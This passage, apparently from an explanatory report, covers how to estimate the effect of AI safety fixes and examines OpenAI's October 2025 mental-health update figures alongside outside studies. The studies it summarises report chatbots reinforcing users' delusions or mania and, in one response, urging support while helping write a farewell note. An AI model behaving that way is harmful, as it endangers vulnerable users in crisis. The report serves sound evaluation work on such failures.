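The two-way fixed-effects regression described earlier can mislead here. Suppose the fix lowers a user's rate by 100 in the first three days and by 130 after that, as old conversations end. When the second half gets the fix on Thursday, its rate falls by 100, while the first half's rate falls by another 30. A comparison that uses the first half as a control from Thursday gives −100 − (−30) = −70, which is smaller than the effect at any time. As *Identification multiplicity across study designs* notes, such a regression produces a weighted sum of the separate effects, some of whose weights can be negative. The developer should compare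 users who have the fix with only those who don't have it yet.

### Alternating between versions

The developer could also give everyone the new version on some days and the old one on others, in random order. This is useful when users affect each other so much that splitting them into groups makes little sense. On a social network, for instance, people see the images a chatbot makes for others and ask for similar ones.

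Alternating between versions also averages out shocks that hit everyone, which a single release date cannot do. Suppose these shocks typically move group A's daily rate by 40, independently from day to day. Over 30 days, with 15 on each version, they contribute a standard error of about 15. Including the sampling error from 20,000 graded conversations brings the combined standard error to about 28.

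The main assumption is that one day's version does not affect the next day's conversations. A person who gets good help on a day with the fix may not need the chatbot the next day, which makes the old version look better than it is. Longer blocks of several days reduce this problem but leave fewer switches to average over.

Leaving half of crisis conversations on the old version is hard to accept. The table compares the designs for a month with 500,000 such conversations and an effect of −130 throughout.

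| Design (invented example) | What it measures in group A | How long the control lasts | Avoidable harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The fix's effect on responses to the recorded conversations | As long as the old version still runs | 0 |
| Holdback of 1% | The full effect, including changes in what people ask | Until the holdback ends | 65 |
| Two stages, three days apart | The full effect over the first three days | Until the second stage | 325 |
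| Alternating days for a month | The effect of a day with the fix | Until the switching stops | 3,250 |

In this example, a staged release causes more avoidable harm than the holdback because half of all users have to wait for the fix. But if the developer would have released it gradually anyway, the measurement adds no further harm.

### When the estimates disagree

Suppose the developer has three estimates for group A: −130 from replay, −150 from a holdback and −100 from the first three days of a staged release. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* separates two reasons why an estimate can differ from the effect one wants to know:

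**estimate − desired effect = bias + difference in what the method measures**

All three numbers could be right. The holdback comparison reflects the loss of users who left because of the fix, while replay does not. If that explains the gap between them, held-back users' conversations should contain more severe opening messages than those of users on the new version. The staged-release estimate covers only the first three days, when some conversations had begun with the old model. The developer can test whether this explains its different result by calculating the holdback's result for the same three days.

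Chance could also explain the gap between −130 and −150. Both estimates use the same recorded rate of 240, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The gap is therefore the difference between the old model's rate in replay (370) and its rate among held-back users (390). That difference of 20 is smaller than its standard error of about 30. Checking whether the two estimates' intervals overlap would be a poor substitute for this calculation, because it ignores the data they share.

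Agreement between methods can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose the grader misses a fifth of the new model's harmful responses but catches all of the old model's. The new model's true rate is then 300, not 240. Replay, a holdback and a forecast could all give −130 when the true effect is −70. Adding more methods that rely on the same grader would not reveal the error, though human labels could. Listing the assumptions behind each estimate therefore helps. Two forecasts from the same four months confirm each other much less strongly than a forecast and a replay do.

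If the developer believes that at least one of two estimates is valid but doesn't know which, *Identification multiplicity across study designs* recommends reporting the range that their intervals cover together. Suppose A's decline had either stopped by the release month, which gives an estimate of −160 (interval about −195 to −125), or continued at its old pace, which gives −130 (interval −170 to −90). The combined range is −195 to −90. Averaging the two estimates would give −145, which is correct only if the decline had slowed by exactly half, and neither forecast assumes that.

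Two estimates that may be biased can still bound the effect if their biases are known to run in opposite directions. If the rate would not have risen without the fix, the before-and-after fall of 160 is at least as large as the true reduction. An alternating design understates the reduction when the fix's benefits carry over into the days without it. If that design gives −110, the effect lies between −160 and −110, apart from sampling error.

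## Reading a published claim: OpenAI's mental-health update of October 2025

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had made undesired responses 65% to 80% less common in three kinds of sensitive conversation: those where the user shows signs of psychosis or mania, those about self-harm or suicide, and those where the user may have become emotionally reliant on the chatbot. The company had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. An outsider has to establish what the update was before judging how much of the reduction it caused.

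### Which change is "the fix"?

OpenAI retrained its default model, GPT-5 Instant, with help from more than 170 clinicians. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

"The fix" could mean the retrained model alone or the model together with other safeguards, and OpenAI's announcement uses both meanings. OpenAI credits the model update with the reductions for psychosis and mania and for emotional reliance, but attributes the reduction for self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model". Even under group parallel trends, comparing the self-harm and psychosis figures would therefore not show how the effect of a single fix differs between the two groups. The other safeguards may also have contributed to the psychosis figure, since nothing suggests that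 OpenAI kept them out of those conversations.

Rerouting alone could lower the rate considerably. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a fifth of sensitive conversations went to an older model with 1,000 undesired responses per 10,000, and the rest went to a default model with 400. The overall rate would be 520. Sending every sensitive conversation to the default model would lower it to 400, a fall of 23%, without retraining. The effects of the hotlines and reminders are harder to assess. A hotline link that the app displays beside a response won't affect the measured rate if the grader reads only the response. A reminder might end some long conversations before the model gives an undesired response.

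Rerouting also contaminated a possible control group. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought the older GPT-4o back for paying users in August, after many people complained about GPT-5. Users who chose GPT-4o did not get the retrained default model, but OpenAI could now move their sensitive conversations to a safer one. They might have made a poor control group anyway, because many chose GPT-4o out of attachment to it.

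### The published figures

OpenAI reported three kinds of evidence, along with estimates of how common the conversations are:

| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| **Real use:** change in undesired responses since the 15 August model | −65% | −65% | about −80% |
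| **Fixed test sets:** compliant responses, previous GPT-5 → new GPT-5 | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| **Clinicians' ratings:** change in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o | −39% (n = 677) | −52% (n = 630) | −42% (n = 507) |

Each test set has more than 1,000 conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.07% is roughly 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. OpenAI therefore had plenty of relevant conversations to grade, but they were hard to find because signs of psychosis or mania appear in only about one message in 10,000. A detector that caught 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would flag about 11 irrelevant messages for every relevant one. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate false positives to find enough real cases. If it changed its detector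 between August and October, the rates for those two months would come from different sets of conversations.

### What the figures from real use identify

OpenAI describes no comparison group for these figures, either in the announcement or in the system card addendum that accompanied it. The company may have used one, but readers can't assume it did, so the figures are best read as pre-post changes, which combine the fix's effect with any change that would have happened without it.

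If the rate for psychosis and mania would have fallen by 30% without the fix, the fix halved it, because 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5. If the rate would have risen by 20%, the fix cut it by 71%. If it would have fallen by 65%, the fix had no effect, although a fall that large in a few weeks seems unlikely without some deliberate change.

There is reason to expect some trend, because August 2025 was an unusual month. OpenAI had just replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and Kirgis and colleagues describe users complaining that the new model had forgotten their rapport. Conversations about emotional reliance may have been especially intense then and calmed down as people adjusted or went back to GPT-4o, which could account for part of the 80%. News coverage of delusions and suicides linked to chatbots also surged that summer. It could have brought more people in crisis to ChatGPT or driven some away, so the direction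 of its effect is unclear.

The outcome also covers more than harmful responses, because OpenAI counts every response that does not fully comply with its written guides to desired behaviour. It used these guides both to train the model and to track the results, so some of the improvement may reflect the model following them more closely in ways that make little difference to users.

### Why the percentages give no contrast in points

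OpenAI did not publish the rates from which the reductions started. Two invented sets of starting rates show why they matter:

| Undesired responses per 10,000 sensitive conversations (invented) | Psychosis and mania, −65% | Emotional reliance, −80% | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups start at 1,000 | 1,000 → 350, a change of −650 | 1,000 → 200, a change of −800 | +150 |
| The groups start at 2,000 and 500 | 2,000 → 700, a change of −1,300 | 500 → 100, a change of −400 | −900 |

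If both rates would have changed by the same number of points without the fix, the fix had a more favourable effect on emotional reliance in the first row and on psychosis and mania in the second. The published percentages are equally consistent with both rows.

An outsider can compare the two rates in percentage terms if both would have changed by the same percentage without the fix. Emotional reliance ended at 20% of its starting rate, and psychosis and mania at 35%. Dividing 20% by 35% gives 0.57, so the fix multiplied the emotional reliance rate by a factor 43% lower than the factor for psychosis and mania. But this result depends heavily on the rounded "about 80%" reduction in emotional reliance, for which OpenAI gives no margin of error. If the reduction were 75%, the factor would be only 29% lower. The complaints about GPT-5 in August also give reason to doubt that the two rates would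 have followed the same trend without the fix.

### What the fixed test sets identify

On a fixed test set, both models answer the same prompts, as in replay, so the difference in their scores estimates the fix's effect on each set, provided that the grader treats both models' responses alike. Compliance rose by 65 points for psychosis and mania, 14 for self-harm and 47 for emotional reliance. With 1,000 conversations, the sampling error on the first figure is about ±3 points. This is strong evidence that the retrained model handles difficult cases better.

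The results on the new sets are weak evidence about the size of the improvement in real use. OpenAI built the sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Failures fell by 89% on the sets and 65% in real use for psychosis and mania, by 61% and 65% for self-harm, and by 94% and about 80% for emotional reliance.

The sets also make it hard to rank the effects. Compliance for self-harm started at 77%, so it could rise by at most 23 points, while compliance for psychosis and mania could rise by 73. Results also vary between sets on the same subject. On two other self-harm tests in the addendum, failures fell by 47% and 44% instead of 61%.

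A test built from known failures can also show improvement when the model hasn't changed. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the original responses came from GPT-4o, but GPT-4o showed the worrying behaviours much less often when the researchers ran it on the same histories. They had expected this because they had selected harmful conversations and a second attempt often turns out better. The replay also lacked things the original product may have had, such as memories of earlier conversations.

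OpenAI ran both the August model and the new model on the new sets, which removes most of this kind of improvement from the comparison. If it had compared the new model's responses with the original failures, it would have credited that improvement to the fix.

The addendum also gives scores for nine categories that the update did not target, such as extremism and hate speech. Eight rose and one fell slightly, with an average rise of 5 points. Either the October model contained other improvements, or training on sensitive conversations made it more careful in general. If "the fix" means only the mental-health training, some of the gain in the targeted categories may have come from something else. A general gain of about 5 points would explain little of the 65-point rise for psychosis and mania. But scores on the addendum's two self-harm tests rose by only 6 and 9 points, not much more than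 the average for the untargeted categories and less than the 12.5-point rise for one of them, sexually exploitative content.

### What the clinicians' ratings identify

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses, which makes their ratings a useful check on the automated graders. But the reductions they found are relative to GPT-4o, not to the August version of GPT-5, so they combine the effect of the October update with the effect of moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

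If the August model already gave 30% fewer undesired responses about psychosis and mania than GPT-4o, a total reduction of 39% means that the October update reduced them by only a further 13%, because 0.61 / 0.70 = 0.87. If the August model was worse than GPT-4o, the update's effect was larger than 39%. The published ratings are consistent with either case.

Sampling error matters more here than for the test sets. If half of the 677 responses came from each model and 40% of GPT-4o's were undesired, the 95% interval for the 39% reduction runs from about 23% to 51%. If the same assumptions hold for self-harm, the difference between this reduction and the 52% reduction for self-harm could easily be due to chance.

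The agreement between clinicians is hard to interpret without knowing how often they rated a response undesired. Two people who each reject a random 20% of responses will agree 68% of the time, so 71% would be barely better than chance. If they each reject a random half, they will agree 50% of the time, and 71% would be respectable. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair".

### An outside test with an unchanged model

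Kirgis and colleagues happened to test OpenAI's models just after the update. They used another AI to play a trusting user in 20-turn conversations, and counted negative behaviours, such as reinforcing delusions, and positive ones, such as pushing back. They then compared their results from early October with those that a co-author, Sam Paech, had collected in mid-August from the same 14 opening prompts.

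Both rounds used the API, the interface programmers use to access a model. OpenAI describes the GPT-5 version tested as the one currently used in ChatGPT. In August it showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but by early October the balance had reversed. GPT-4o's behaviour was about the same in both rounds.

GPT-4o is an untreated group here, and OpenAI's figures from real use have no such group. If the simulated user or the grader had changed between the two rounds, GPT-4o's results would probably have changed too. The test is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 itself changed between mid-August and early October. Kirgis and colleagues do not attribute the reversal to the 3 October update, but the timing is consistent with that explanation.

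The test used 14 conversations per model in each round, and only some of them were about mania or psychosis, so it cannot confirm a reduction of 65%. The app can also behave differently from the API. In October, GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, though the difference was much smaller for GPT-5.

### The May 2026 update

OpenAI's next figures come from a release addressing risks that emerge gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces *safety summaries*, short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger. If someone mentions suicidal thoughts in one conversation and asks an apparently harmless question in another, the summary can alert the model to the connection.

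OpenAI compared responses in everyday chats with and without the summaries, and users showed no meaningful preference. Unlike the October figures from real use, this comparison isolates one component. If the summaries have no effect on everyday chats, those chats could serve as a zero-effect group for measuring what the summaries do in crisis conversations. But users' preferences do not show whether the rate of undesired responses changed. OpenAI also gives no sample size or interval, so a reader cannot tell how large a difference the test could have missed.

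The company measured safety separately, on test conversations that imitate high-risk situations:

| Increase in safe responses after the May update | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Warning signs spread over several conversations | 39% | 52% |

The second row is for GPT-5.5 Instant, which was the default model at the time. A different group has the larger gain in each row, so a developer that ran only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about where the fix helped most.

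These percentages are not comparable with October's, because they count safe responses instead of undesired ones. For example, rises from 40% to 60% safe and from 60% to 90% safe are both 50% improvements, but the first removes a third of the failures and the second removes three quarters.

An outsider can still work out an upper limit on the starting rate. The rate of safe responses can't exceed 100%, so if it improved by 50%, at most two thirds of responses in the long self-harm conversations were safe before. If OpenAI means percentage points, the limit is one half. In October, OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. The models changed between the two reports, but the drop from over 95% to at most two thirds more likely reflects a harder test. Because the rate depends on the test's difficulty, neither percentage shows how often ChatGPT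 responds safely to real users.

### Transluce's simulated users

The broadest outside evidence comes from Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions from eight developers. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and AI judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with clinical experts. The same simulated users talked to each model and replied to what it wrote, so the tests can show a conversation getting worse over several messages.

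The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. These results support OpenAI's claim that its models have improved, but they don't show how much the October update contributed, because the gap between GPT-4o and the models of 2026 includes the effects of many releases. Other developers' models also improved, so it is doubtful that a rival's chatbot could serve as an untreated group in a study of OpenAI's fixes.

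The gap may also be larger than the one users experienced. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, because the developers had withdrawn them from their apps. Kirgis and colleagues had found about 70% more negative behaviour from GPT-4o through the API than in the app. But Transluce found that, for the models it could test both ways, the apps were not generally safer, apart from displaying banners with links to help.

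Newer models often combine helpful and harmful behaviour in one response, as Axios reported in *Study* (2026). A model may urge someone to seek support and still help write a farewell note. A grader that checks mainly for a hotline number would pass that response, while one that checks for the note would fail it.

To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats. But Transluce designed many of the users as difficult edge cases, so its percentages are not rates in real use. Converting them to real rates would require knowing how often each kind of user appears. The same limit applies to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents an open test developed with more than 80 mental-health experts. Outsiders can use the test to compare any model versions they can still access, but only on the test's own conversations.

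### The figures an outsider would have needed

OpenAI could have let outsiders estimate the fix's effect in real use by publishing a few more numbers for each of the three groups:

| Figure | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|
| Undesired responses per 10,000 sensitive conversations before and after 3 October, and the number graded | Calculate each change and contrast in points, with a margin of error |
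| The same rate for each of the seven weeks from 15 August to 3 October, and for the weeks afterwards | Check whether the rate was already falling and whether the groups moved in parallel |
| The August model's rate on October's conversations | Separate the fix's effect on responses from changes in what users asked |
| The date rerouting began and the share of conversations it moved | Judge how much of the fall the retrained model could have caused |
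| Error rates for the detector and grader in both periods, based on human labels | Correct the measured rates |
| Rates for users still waiting for the update, if OpenAI released it in stages | Estimate the full effect over the first days, including any effect on what people ask |

The third row would have helped most. Suppose the rate for psychosis and mania fell from 1,000 to 350, a drop of 65%, and a replay of October's conversations gave the August model a rate of 800. The fix would have lowered the rate by 450, or 56%, and changes in what users asked would account for the other 200. OpenAI could have published the August model's rate in the replay without revealing anyone's conversation.
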